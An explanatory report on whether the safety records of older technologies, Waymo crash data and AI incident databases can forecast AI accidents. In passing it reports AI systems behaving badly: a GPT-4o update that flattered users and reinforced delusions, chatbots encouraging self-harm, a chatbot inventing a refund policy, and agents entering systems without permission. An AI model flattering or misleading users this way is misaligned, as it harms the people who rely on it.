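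Gene therapy recovered after deaths in early trials. In September 1999 Jesse Gelsinger, an 18-year-old with an inherited liver disorder, died at the University of Pennsylvania after a severe immune reaction to the virus that carried the new gene. The federal drug regulator stopped the university's gene-therapy trials. In two European trials for children born without working immune systems, the inserted genes triggered leukaemia in five of the 20 patients, one of whom died. Researchers then switched to other viruses and redesigned the ones that had caused leukaemia. The treatments still carry risks, and several patients died after receiving newer ones between 2020 and 2025.

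### Survivorship bias

Most commonly used learning curves come from technologies that lasted. Judgments based on them are prone to survivorship bias because the curves mostly leave out technologies that were abandoned.

Suppose many new technologies each start with 100 accidents per million uses. After 20 years, the rate has fallen to 20 for a third of them, fallen to 50 for another third, and risen to 120 for the rest.

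| Technologies counted | Average rate after 20 years | Halving time |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 63 | 30 years |
| Only the better two-thirds | 35 | 13 years |

If people abandon the worst third of the technologies, only the second row remains in the historical record. A forecaster who relies on that record will expect a new technology to improve more than twice as fast as the full set did, and will miss the one-in-three chance that it becomes more dangerous.

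The size of the bias is unknown because nobody can observe how an abandoned technology would have developed. Gene therapy might have looked like a failure to someone who stopped watching in 2003. Airships might also have become much safer with helium and better weather forecasts.

The same example can be read more hopefully, because abandoning a dangerous technology is one way society limits harm. If people who used the worst third switch to the others, they face an average rate of 35 instead of 63. The surviving technologies' record is then a fair forecast of how dangerous the technologies still in use will be after 20 years, but not of how quickly any one of them will improve.

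That forecast leaves out the harm done before people stop using a technology, and stopping can take a long time. Drug companies withdrew thalidomide about four years after it went on sale, but leaded petrol stayed on sale for 98 years. Regulators could halt gene-therapy trials quickly because few patients were involved and every trial needed permission.

Giving up a technology is also easier when people have a substitute. Adobe's Flash Player had a long history of security flaws, and Adobe withdrew it at the end of 2020, after web browsers could play video and animation without it. Users can give up a single program, but banks, hospitals and airlines have no practical substitute for software as a whole.

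## What do crash data from driverless cars show?

Driverless cars have the best-measured accident record of any AI system. Miles driven are a good measure of their exposure, as for other cars, and since 2021 NHTSA has required companies to report crashes that happen while a car is driving itself or within 30 seconds afterwards. California has required crash reports since 2014, which researchers can use to check incident databases compiled from press coverage. But no national rule requires companies to report mileage, and only Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes enough mileage data for researchers to compare its crash rate directly with that of human drivers, so the record is mostly Waymo's.

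### Waymo's own figures

Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. They had 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, 82% fewer than the benchmark of 3.77 for human drivers. They also had 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone. These rates imply about 182 injury crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023, and three serious crashes where they would have had 58. Allowing for chance in such a small count, the reduction in serious crashes is probably between 85% and 99%.

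The human benchmark is harder to produce than the Waymo figure. Waymo's researchers start with police-reported crashes and estimated mileage in the counties where the cars operate, excluding freeways. They count crashed vehicles instead of crashes. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, counting crashes gives one per 200 miles, even though each driver crashed after 100. The researchers then give more weight to the neighbourhoods where Waymo drives most.

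Finally, they correct for underreporting, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are never reported to the police. Without this correction, the benchmark would be about 2.6 instead of 3.77, and Waymo's reduction would be 74%. Waymo makes no such correction for crashes in which an airbag opens, and these were also 82% rarer, so the correction can't explain most of the difference.

### The insurers' study

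*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), used a different method and reached a similar result. It covered about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. Companies had to report even tiny scrapes in those years, so the three researchers read each report and counted a crash only if at least two of them agreed that a reasonable person would have called the police. The 64 crashes that met this test give a rate of 1.28 per million miles, 68% below the human rate of 4.06. Counting all 372 driverless Waymo crashes in the sample would give 7.4 per million, well above the human rate. Injury crashes were 81% less frequent than for human drivers.

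The test is subjective, but moderate errors would not reverse the result. In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) used a language model to apply a similar test to reports from all companies. The model accepted 26.8% of them, while the insurers accepted 21.6% of theirs. If the insurers missed enough Waymo crashes to explain the difference, the reduction would still be about 61%.

Austin was the exception, with a crash rate 3% above the human rate in the paper and 4% above it in IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there, according to Collision Repair Mag, so the rate comes from two crashes. With one fewer crash, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate. Waymo has since driven 21 million miles in Austin and reports 84% fewer injury crashes.

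The two sources agree closely on the overall reduction in injury crashes, but less closely on individual cities:

| Area | Waymo's figures to June 2026: Waymo / human | Reduction | IIHS, 2021–24: Waymo / human | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 / 1.95 | 71% | 0.25 / 1.33 | 81% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 / 6.71 | 90% | 0.31 / 1.27 | 76% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 / 2.49 | 65% | 0.39 / 1.73 | 77% |
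| Austin | 0.52 / 3.25 | 84% | 0 / 1.42 | too few miles |
| Atlanta | 0.81 / 6.44 | 87% | not studied | |
| All areas | 0.67 / 3.77 | 82% | 0.28 / 1.49 | 81% |

Waymo reports higher rates for its cars than the insurers do, partly because it counts any alleged injury, while the insurers mostly left out Waymo crashes in which someone complained of pain but went home. Waymo's human benchmarks are also higher, and in Phoenix and Los Angeles the 32% correction explains almost all of the difference. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is more than three times the insurers' even without the correction. This gap matters because San Francisco accounts for about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo says its cars avoided.

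The insurers' benchmark covers the whole urban area, including suburbs, while Waymo's cars drive mostly in denser districts, where human drivers crash more often. Waymo's benchmark is probably the fairer one for San Francisco, but it depends on good estimates of how much people drive in each neighbourhood. With the insurers' San Francisco rate, corrected for underreporting, Waymo's overall reduction would be about 71%.

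### Is the average driver the right comparison?

The human benchmark includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) points out that Waymo might look less impressive compared with attentive, sober drivers. Nobody publishes the mileage of sober drivers, so researchers can't easily calculate their crash rate. But to match Waymo's figures, sober drivers would need an injury crash rate less than a fifth of the average driver's.

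*Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (Jang, 2026) describes a study that compared insurance claims over 25.3 million Waymo miles with claims for human-driven cars. Injury claims were 92% less frequent for Waymo than for all human-driven cars and 90% less frequent than for the latest models, so the age of the human-driven cars made little difference. But Waymo had only two injury claims, and it collaborated on the study with the insurer Swiss Re.

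Waymo's cars also often drive empty, so fewer people can be hurt in a crash. About half of the Waymos in the insurers' 64 crashes had nobody inside. In Jang's data on all companies, 28% of crashes injured someone, compared with 44% of those in which the driverless car had a passenger. Applying the higher share to every Waymo crash would shrink the insurers' 81% reduction to roughly 70%. Empty cars can't explain the fall in crashes that set off airbags, because airbags open whether or not anyone is on board.

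Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle safety specialist at Carnegie Mellon University, has argued that a good average is not enough, because the cars could still drive carelessly in some situations or shift risk onto pedestrians. Waymo's figures show no such shift, with 93% fewer pedestrian injury crashes and 86% fewer cyclist injury crashes than human drivers. The insurers' data include only one pedestrian crash and three cyclist crashes, which is too few to confirm this, and the cyclist rate was slightly above the rate for human drivers.

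Both sets of results cover only ordinary streets. Waymo has begun using freeways, where higher speeds make a mistake more dangerous. According to Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, a Waymo strayed onto a freeway near the Golden Gate Bridge in October 2025 and stopped in a traffic lane. An SUV trying to get around it hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. Waymo's comparison leaves out such a crash, both because it happened on a freeway and because nothing touched the Waymo. Leaving out crashes without contact is fair, because police data would usually leave out a human driver in the same position too, but it hides a kind of harm that overcautious cars may cause more often.

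### Is there a learning curve?

Waymo's advantage over human drivers has hardly changed as its mileage has grown. *Waymo driverless million mile safety compare human* (techyes, 2023) reports that after 7.1 million miles, its cars had 0.41 injury crashes per million miles, 85% fewer than the human benchmark of 2.78. The journal version of that study puts the reduction at 80%. At 271 million miles, the reduction is 82%. If Waymo had learned as American drivers did, with an exponent b of 0.49, a 38-fold increase in experience would have cut its crash rate to about a sixth of its earlier level.

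The early figure comes from only three crashes, so the true reduction at that point could have been from 56% to 97%. Even if it was 56%, b would be only about 0.25. Waymo's reduction was already 82% at the end of 2025, after 170.7 million miles. It was still 82% after another 100 million, so those miles must have been about as safe, compared with human driving, as the earlier ones.

The insurers' yearly figures are more encouraging. Waymo's crash rate fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, and its injury crash rate fell from 0.66 to 0.20. Both rates fell in Phoenix and in San Francisco, so a change in the mix of cities doesn't explain the improvement. But there were only six injury crashes in 2023 and eight in 2024. If the risk of an injury crash had stayed the same, the injury crash rate would still have fallen at least that much by chance about 3% of the time. The overall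 crash rate fell by less, and that fall could easily be due to chance.

A flat curve can also hide learning. Google started the project in 2009, and a curve that begins at the first driverless mile leaves out the experience gained in years of supervised testing. Waymo has also kept expanding to new cities. Its reduction is 65% in Los Angeles and 90% in San Francisco, so the total can change just because the share of driving in each city shifts.

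Human drivers may also limit how far Waymo's crash rate can fall. Understanding AI reviewed 78 crashes that involved an injury or an opened airbag, and in 48 of them another vehicle hit a Waymo from behind. In Waymo's data, rear-end collisions account for 88 of about 182 injury crashes, and the reduction is only 48% for these collisions, compared with 96% for crashes at intersections. Better software could prevent most of the crashes that Waymo causes without changing the total much.

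Software updates make the curve harder to interpret. Jang's paper on insurance treats each release as a sudden change in the risk. Waymo pools crash data from all its releases to get enough crashes for reliable statistics, so its 271 million miles are weaker evidence about the current version than the same distance would be for an unchanged machine. The data show that Waymo kept a large advantage over human drivers while it updated its software and entered new cities, but not how fast the company learns or whether the next version will be as good.

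### Too few miles to compare deaths

At the national rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, 271 million miles of driving would result in about three deaths. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths reliably.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, worked out in 2016 how many miles such a comparison would take. The chance of seeing no deaths is

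chance of no deaths = e^(−death rate × miles).

If a driverless fleet had the same death rate as human drivers, its chance of having no deaths would fall to 5% when the expected number of deaths reached about three. At a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, that takes 275 million miles. A fleet that drove that far without a death would show, with 95% confidence, that it was no deadlier than human drivers.

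Waymo has driven almost that far, but people have died in crashes involving its cars. Bauranov's *A Crash Course for Robotaxis* counts two deaths in the first 200 million miles. In a fatal crash in September 2025, a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo, fell into the road and was hit by another car. With two deaths, the same test requires about 570 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20% requires about 96 deaths. The cars would have to drive 8.8 billion miles to reach that number if they are as deadly as human drivers, and farther if they are safer. According to Clubic, Waymo added 50 million miles between April and June 2026. At that pace, 8.8 billion miles would take more than 40 years, though a growing fleet would take less time.

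Waymo's record of two deaths in 200 million miles is no evidence that its death rate differs from that of human drivers, who would have had 2.2 over that distance at the national rate. Bauranov nevertheless calls Waymo's rate somewhat better. The insurers' data allow a closer comparison. On ordinary streets in the areas the insurers studied, human drivers were in 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles, or 4.4 per 200 million. If Waymo's true rate were the same, it would still have had two or fewer fatal crashes about one time in five.

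The fall in serious injuries is better evidence about deaths, because many crashes that seriously injure people could have killed them. It is a good reason to expect fewer deaths, but not to assume that deaths will also fall by 95%.

### Uber, Cruise and the companies without mileage

Waymo's record also suffers from survivorship bias, because two of its rivals shut down their programmes after serious crashes. In March 2018 an Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, with a human supervisor in the driver's seat. In October 2023 a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a robotaxi from Cruise, a General Motors company. The robotaxi ran her over, failed to detect her underneath and dragged her 20 feet as it pulled over. Even compulsory reporting depends on companies describing their crashes honestly, and Cruise's report left out the dragging,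 as Bauranov recounts. Cruise lost its permit, its chief executive resigned, and General Motors later closed the company.

Teoh and colleagues found 38 driverless Cruise crashes in 2023 serious enough to report to the police, and 16 for Waymo. They lacked comparable mileage data for Cruise, so they could not calculate whether its cars were more dangerous. Comparable mileage data are also missing for Tesla and Amazon's Zoox. Tesla also redacts the descriptions in its crash reports, so outsiders often can't tell what happened.

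Because mileage data were missing, Jang compared the mix of crash types for driverless cars and human drivers. The share of crashes that involved only one vehicle was 19% to 56% as large for driverless cars as for human drivers, depending on the definitions used. The share in which one vehicle turned across another's path was also less than half as large for driverless cars. But driverless cars could have smaller shares of these crash types and still crash more often than human drivers.

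### Do robotaxi companies learn from each other?

Bauranov, a former aviation-safety researcher, argues that robotaxi companies repeat one another's mistakes. Eight months after the Cruise accident, a Waymo hit a metal barrier, tried to pull over and pushed the barrier into five parked vehicles. Both cars should have stopped after a collision but kept moving. Two accidents aren't enough to tell how often this happens, but Bauranov says federal reports contain other cases in which robotaxis kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets.

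Waymo has also struggled to correct its cars' mistakes. Schools in Austin recorded 19 cases of its cars illegally passing stopped school buses, and schools in Atlanta recorded six. Waymo sent a software fix to more than 3,000 cars, then recalled them in December 2025. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* reports that NHTSA began investigating in November 2026 whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents happened after Waymo said every car had received it. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

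Human error was also a cause. In January 2026, a Waymo stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent a remote assistant a query about whether the bus had its signals on. The assistant wrongly answered no, according to Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026), and the car drove on. Five other vehicles also passed the bus, so human drivers made the same error. Nobody was hurt, so the incident doesn't affect Waymo's crash rate.

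Crash rates also miss some common-cause failures, in which one event disables many cars at once. When a power cut switched off traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stalled at junctions across the city. Staff had to retrieve at least 63 of them, and one emergency vehicle was delayed by 40 minutes, according to HeadTopics' *NHTSA Questions Waymo School Bus Fix*. A human driver can also freeze at a dead traffic light, but thousands of drivers are unlikely to do so at the same time.

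NHTSA can order a recall when one company's cars share a defect. Bauranov wants NHTSA to be able to do what the aviation regulator can, which is to make every company test for a dangerous behaviour after one company's car shows it. A repair to Waymo's code may be useless to Tesla, whose software is different, but both companies can test whether their cars stay still after hitting someone. Bauranov also wants companies to report near misses, which the federal rules leave out. Only a few companies would have to cooperate, since Waymo provides more than 95% of American robotaxi rides. Their cars also record far more about each incident than most human-driven cars do.

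## What do records of AI incidents show?

The number of recorded AI incidents has more than doubled since 2023, but the records don't show whether AI systems have become more dangerous. Although Waymo publishes how far its cars drive, the public doesn't know how much people use most other AI systems or what share of the harm from them is recorded. The records come mainly from the press.

### How an event gets into the databases

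The AI Incident Database opened to the public in 2020. Its short definition of an incident is "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated" (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022, *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants*). *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) explains that words such as "accident" and "malfunction" would have left out intended harm. The database therefore includes both driverless-car crashes and frauds in which the software worked as the criminal intended.

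Human editors at the AI Incident Database review each submitted report, usually a news article, and decide whether it describes a new incident or one already on the list. They file a danger that has not yet harmed anyone as an "issue". If a face-recognition system misidentifies hundreds of people in much the same way, they can record one incident and treat the rest as "variants", because they don't have time to index each case. Aviation has clear definitions of an accident, but there is no agreed definition of AI, so the editors apply a set of rules that grows as new cases arise. A new rule can change the number of recorded incidents even if the number of actual incidents stays the same.

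The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, runs the other main record, the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor. The monitor's software collects news in many languages and groups articles about the same event. The OECD counts an event as an incident if an AI system directly or indirectly injures people, disrupts critical infrastructure, violates rights, or damages property, communities or the environment. A hazard is an event that could have led to such harm.

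The monitor finds far more incidents than the human editors of the AI Incident Database do. It recorded 435 in January 2026, its highest monthly figure, according to Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026*. The database has 362 for all of 2025. Both depend on what journalists choose to cover, and the database leans towards English-language media and prominent events. Slow or widely spread harm, such as a biased hiring program that turns away a few extra applicants each week, is much less likely to make the news than a crash.

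Companies seldom report AI incidents themselves. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) combined the two databases with a third, merged the duplicates and found 9,001 incidents between 2016 and early September 2026. They could compare 1,901 of these with companies' mandatory filings with US securities regulators. The companies had reported fewer than 2% of the incidents, and half of the incidents involved a type of risk that the company had not disclosed before or after the event.

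News outlets also report on the incident databases that draw on their coverage. Early in 2026, a blog post from the AI Incident Database called fraud using deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio of real people) "a default business model". Four days later, a Guardian headline described the post as a study.

### The yearly counts

Stanford's AI Index takes its yearly incident totals from the AI Incident Database. *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (Reuel, 2025) reports 233 incidents for 2024, up 56.4% from 2023, which implies 149 that year. The next edition reports 362 for 2025, a further 55% increase.

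These figures change as editors add older events. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2024* (2024) listed 123 incidents for 2023, so the count for that year grew by 21% within about a year. The 56.4% increase therefore comes from comparing the first published count for 2024 with a more complete count for 2023. Comparing the first published counts for both years gives an increase of 89%.

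The delay before an event enters the database varies widely. It averages 170 days for driverless cars. The median for deepfakes has been one day since 2021, but some events before 2019 took several years to appear. The most recent months can therefore look safer than they were.

There is no full-year count for 2026 yet. McGregor's May 2026 total of 6,173 is the number of reports, and one incident can have many. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) describes more than 750 incidents with over 3,000 reports. By October 2025 there were about 1,200 incidents with 5,300 reports. At the October 2025 ratio, 6,173 reports would correspond to about 1,400 incidents.

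### Why these counts are not rates

Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* that raw counts of AI incidents, like those for older technologies, depend on how dangerous each use is, how much the technology is used, and what share of incidents is recorded. The database's count rose 2.4-fold between 2023 and 2025, but wider use of AI and greater press interest could explain the whole increase.

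Entries can also represent very different amounts of harm. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm among US users, or failed to discourage them. They found two entries for 2024, each about one person. They found twelve for 2025: six were about individuals, three described safety tests, and three were composite accounts that drew on sources such as a statement by OpenAI about its users. They estimated that these twelve entries represented between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. The number of entries rose sixfold, but the estimated number of cases rose at least 5,000-fold, mostly because somebody had published an estimate covering many users.

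Unlike a simple count of incidents, a survey can estimate the share of organisations that had them. In a survey by the AI Index and the consultancy McKinsey, 8% of organisations reported AI incidents in both 2024 and 2025. Among those that did, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%. So incidents may have become more frequent at the affected organisations without spreading to a larger share of all organisations. But organisations can report only what they notice, and the survey doesn't measure how much more they used AI in 2025.

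### Testing the press record against compulsory reports

*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests how well press-based records follow real accidents. It uses driverless cars because California requires companies that test them to report every collision within ten days, and their total mileage every year.

One study compared monthly incidents in the AI Incident Database with collisions reported to California from January 2019 to February 2025. It gives this period as 85 months, but those dates span only 74. The highest monthly count was four incidents in the database and 22 collisions in California. The correlation was only 0.12. Shifting one series to allow for late press reports raised it to at most 0.20, which was still not statistically significant.

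Abraham and colleagues also borrowed a method from public health, where officials often have to judge the stage of an epidemic from incomplete data. They sorted each month into one of six phases, from no known incidents through rapid growth to rare and under control, first using the press record and then using the collision reports. The two agreed in 15.3% of months, and chance alone would have produced 9.7%. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance:

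kappa = (actual agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.153 − 0.097) ÷ (1 − 0.097) = 0.06.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance.

This result makes the press record look slightly worse than it should. The database had no incidents in 46 of the 85 months, while California had collisions in every month, so those 46 could never match. In the other 39 months, the phases agreed about 13 times, compared with about eight expected by chance. The two sources also cover somewhat different events, because the database includes a few crashes in other states and some involving Teslas under human supervision. With an average of less than one incident a month, even a random sample of collisions would follow the total only loosely.

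The press record still missed changes that matter to a regulator. A statistical test for sudden shifts found five in the collision reports and three in the press record, and only two coincided. When Cruise stopped operating in October 2023, its reported collisions fell from between six and eight a month to almost none, but the press record showed no shift at that time.

The number of press-reported incidents was almost flat between December 2020 and November 2024, but incidents per million miles appeared to fall. In the main analysis, that fall could easily be due to chance (p = 0.27). An appendix cites a different model in which the decline was highly significant (p < 0.001), so the strength of the evidence depends on the method.

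Abraham and colleagues conclude that experts who know the industry can still use the press record. As evidence, they identify three main turning points: Waymo's first collision in 2016, Cruise's arrival in the database in 2022 and its withdrawal in 2023. This is weak support, because they already knew what had happened. They also assume that companies rarely make their cars less safe, so the number of incidents depends mostly on mileage. That may well be true of driverless cars, but people use safety records to find out how safety changes, and here part of the answer is assumed.

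### Did deepfakes become more dangerous in 2022?

No government counts deepfakes, so Abraham and colleagues had no official record to compare with the 296 deepfake incidents in the database from March 2017 to September 2025. These incidents averaged fewer than one a month until early 2022 and 6.5 a month afterwards.

To estimate exposure, the researchers counted the "stars", a kind of bookmark, that users of the code-sharing website GitHub had given to eight free deepfake programs. They halved the weight of each star every two years because old programs fall out of use. They also used Google searches for "deepfake" to adjust for public attention. The adjusted level of incidents rose in March 2022 and stayed higher for the remaining 43 months.

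GitHub stars are a poor measure of exposure because they reflect how many programmers took an interest in a program, not how many fakes were made with it. One person can make thousands of fakes without giving a star, and many people use commercial apps that are not on GitHub. If the number of fakes grew much faster than the number of stars, the harm per fake could have fallen while the adjusted figure rose.

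The adjusted figure measures how far each month lay above or below a curve that Abraham and colleagues fitted to allow for growth over time, so it is also not really a rate. They credit a change in TikTok's rules in August 2020 with a large drop in risk, but the average number of recorded incidents rose slightly around then, from 0.2 to 0.3 a month. The risk appeared to drop because the model predicted more incidents than were recorded.

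The date and permanence of the change are also uncertain. Abraham and colleagues link the shift to two programs, Roop and FaceFusion, but both came out in 2023. Their analysis using five periods instead of three puts the main jump in January 2023. In the last period, from February to September 2025, the adjusted figure returned to near its long-run average, even though the database recorded 13.2 incidents a month, the most so far. Deepfake incidents clearly became more common in the press, but this evidence can't show whether deepfake tools became more harmful for a given amount of use.

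### What companies will have to report

Compulsory reporting could make the record more complete, but the first laws cover only part of the harm. Under the European Union's AI Act, companies will have to tell national authorities about serious incidents involving "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models report to the EU's AI Office. An incident is serious if it leads to a death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of fundamental-rights law, or serious damage to property or the environment. Mengesha and colleagues object that this definition leaves out many harms most people would call serious.

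California's narrower law applies to a handful of developers of the most advanced models and covers catastrophic harm, security breaches and loss of control over a model. Harm is catastrophic under the law if one incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in damage. New York's similar law takes effect in 2027. As of May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required reports specifically about AI incidents.

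One advantage of a high threshold is that companies are less likely to overlook or hide a disaster than a minor fault. But disasters are rare, so several years without a report would be weak evidence about the risk. The laws will also be of little use to outside researchers, because neither the EU nor the two states require companies to publish their reports. Researchers who study robotaxis, by contrast, can read the federal crash reports.

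### Turning counts into rates

Calculating a rate also requires a measure of exposure, and companies publish little about how much people use their systems. Mengesha and colleagues suggest starting with a question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to the danger, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The next table does this for five kinds of harm.

| Harmful event | Exposure to divide by | Who could supply it |
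|---|---|---|
| Driverless-car collision | Miles driven without a human driver | Car companies |
| Chatbot encourages self-harm | Conversations in which users seek help with such thoughts | Chatbot companies |
| Arrest after a false face match | Face searches by police | Police forces |
| Fraud with a cloned voice | People who receive such calls | Population surveys |
| AI agent enters a system without permission | Hours of agent work, or tasks attempted | AI developers and their customers |

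For AI agents, which carry out tasks by themselves, such as writing and running programs, the incident rate could rise or fall depending on whether it is measured per user or per hour of use. Suppose a million users run agents for 10 million hours in one year and have 100 incidents. The next year, two million users run them for 60 million hours and have 300 incidents. Incidents per million users rise from 100 to 150, but incidents per million hours fall from 10 to 5. The hourly rate is the better measure of how safely the agents work, while the rate per user shows how much danger each user faces.

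Without data from companies, analysts can combine partial sources, such as surveys and estimates of market size. As with old accident statistics, the trend is reliable only if the errors stay constant over time, and press coverage of AI has probably changed. Mengesha and colleagues recommend giving no estimate if the plausible values differ by a factor of more than 100.

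## Can these histories forecast AI accidents, given how fast AI is deployed?

The older records can give a rough range for the number of AI incidents in the next few years, but the forecast depends mostly on how fast AI use grows. The records give little idea of how bad the worst incident will be.

### Three forecasts for 2030

OpenAI's ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in November 2023 and 1.2 billion by October 2026, according to a list in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026). The number grew by about 134% a year on average, but by 50% from October 2025 to October 2026, when it rose from 800 million. Kantrowitz reports in *OpenAI* that 200 million of the new users arrived in 60 days, a pace that would triple the total in a year if sustained.

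If ChatGPT's weekly users grew 134% a year, there would be about 36 billion of them by October 2030, more than four times the world's population. Growth of 50% a year would bring the number to about 6 billion, which is also hard to believe. Use could still grow 134% a year if each person used AI much more.

The next table assumes 100 incidents a month in October 2026. This number is arbitrary because nobody knows the true one, but the choice doesn't affect the comparison. The last three columns show the monthly number in October 2030 if the incident rate follows that of air travel, American roads, or software, whose rate shows no sign of falling steadily.

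| Yearly growth in use | Use in 2030 (2026 = 1) | Rate halves every 9 years (air travel) | Rate halves every 20 years (roads) | Rate does not fall (software) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1 | 73 | 87 | 100 |
| 50% | 5 | 370 | 440 | 510 |
| 134% | 30 | 2,200 | 2,600 | 3,000 |

The choice of history hardly matters over four years. In every row, the highest forecast is only about a third above the lowest, because even the airlines' rate doesn't fall far in that time. But raising growth from 50% to 134% multiplies every forecast by six.

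The choice of history changes the forecast more if companies learn from use rather than from the passing of time. By October 2026, ChatGPT had roughly 1.7 billion user-years of use (a user-year is one weekly user for one year). At 50% annual growth, that total would reach about 14 billion by October 2030, eight times as many. The 100 monthly incidents would then rise to about 180 with the learning exponent of American roads, 0.49, or fall to about 35 with that of US airlines, 1.3. Both kinds of model fit the road data about equally well, so those data can't be used to choose between them for AI.

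### AI's own trend so far

AI's incident rate may be falling much faster than the rates in any of these histories. Trout and colleagues report two indices calculated by an AI insurance firm. One combines press-reported incidents, lawsuits, and reports and actions against harmful content at OpenAI and Anthropic, and rose 3.8-fold between 2023 and 2025. The other combines users, messages, computing and business spending, and rose 19-fold. Incidents per unit of use therefore fell by about 80%, halving roughly every ten months. Even so, if both trends lasted another four years, incidents would rise 14-fold.

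Trout and colleagues warn that the data are too noisy for strong conclusions. There are only three yearly values, and the incident index mixes actual harm with harm that companies prevented. The one comparison within a single company shows a smaller improvement. OpenAI's moderation figures rose 5.1-fold from 2024 to 2025 while ChatGPT messages rose 5.8-fold, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. At that pace, the ratio would take about five years to halve. The true improvement could be greater, because a company that looks harder for violations will find more of them.

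### None of the forecasts covers severity

Counting 500 incidents treats a wrong answer about refunds the same as a cyberattack that shuts down hospitals. Trout and colleagues think the worst AI losses are growing. In their example from 2022, an Air Canada chatbot invented a refund policy. By 2025, a solar company was suing Google, claiming it had lost contracts worth tens of millions of dollars because of false statements in Google's AI search results.

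But the largest loss tends to grow with the number of losses, even if each incident is no more dangerous than before. If AI losses had the same heavy tail as nuclear accidents, a 3.8-fold rise in incidents would by itself make the typical largest loss about 11 times as large.

The leading AI companies have disclosed no incident that caused more than $1 billion in damage or widespread deaths, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Four years without such an incident since ChatGPT's launch are compatible with a rate as high as one every 16 months. The present risk may be even higher, because more than half of all ChatGPT use took place in the last of those four years.

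### Use spreads in months, but rules take years

ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years, while Facebook took eight and a half, according to The News in Data's *ChatGPT reached a billion weekly users in under four years*. The main response to each disaster examined earlier came after a median of two years. American driving grew by about 13% in a typical two-year period between 1921 and 1972. If AI use grew by 50% a year, it would more than double in two years, so the same delay would expose many more people to an unfixed danger.

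Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute that AI spreads unusually fast where accidents matter most. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they distinguish the invention of AI methods from their adoption, which they argue takes decades in safety-critical work because organisations have to change how they operate and regulators want evidence. Many of ChatGPT's weekly users may only be using it for low-risk tasks, such as finding recipes. Driverless cars fit this argument well, since Google started its project in 2009 and Waymo still serves a limited number of cities.

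Their argument is weaker for AI agents that work on computers. A company can give an agent access to its systems in an afternoon, often without asking a regulator, and the agent may then be able to reach other companies' systems.

### Models change quickly, but so do the lessons

Developers often replace an AI model before anyone has much experience with it. As with a redesigned rocket, part of the old model's safety record may not apply to the new one.

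Trout and colleagues say this speed could help AI become safer quickly, though they don't predict that it will. They estimate that one cycle of developing a system, deploying it and learning from its use takes about 8 months for AI agents, compared with 10 years for cars, 45 for aircraft and 50 for nuclear plants.

By the same figures, though, a shorter cycle has not always meant faster improvement. Aircraft had a much longer cycle than cars, but their death rate halved in less than half the time. If AI improved as much per cycle as cars did, its incident rate would halve every 16 months. With use growing 50% a year, monthly incidents would then fall from 100 to about 63 by 2030. If AI improved as much per cycle as aircraft did, the rate would halve every seven weeks, which is hardly credible.

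Frequent replacement also gives hidden faults less time to do harm. Asbestos stayed in buildings for decades, but developers rebuild much of the software around AI every few months.

### One fault can reach everyone, and so can the repair

Three companies supply the models behind more than 80% of business uses of AI, according to Trout and colleagues, so a fault in one model can affect thousands of businesses at once. In spring 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users, OpenAI made the chatbot's main model, GPT-4o, more agreeable. Users found that it flattered them and could reinforce their delusions, and OpenAI withdrew the update a week later.

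A company that runs its own model can replace it for everyone within hours, while a carmaker has to wait for owners to bring in their cars. But somebody must first notice the fault, and even a quick repair can come too late. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty update after 78 minutes, but by then it had crashed millions of computers.

Staged release, in which a small group gets an update first, can limit the harm. If OpenAI had tried the agreeable model on 1% of users for a week, about 5 million people would have used it instead of 500 million. The flattery was common enough for such a trial to reveal it. But if a fault seriously harmed one user in 10 million, the trial would have only a 39% chance of including even one case, while a full release would harm about 50 people.

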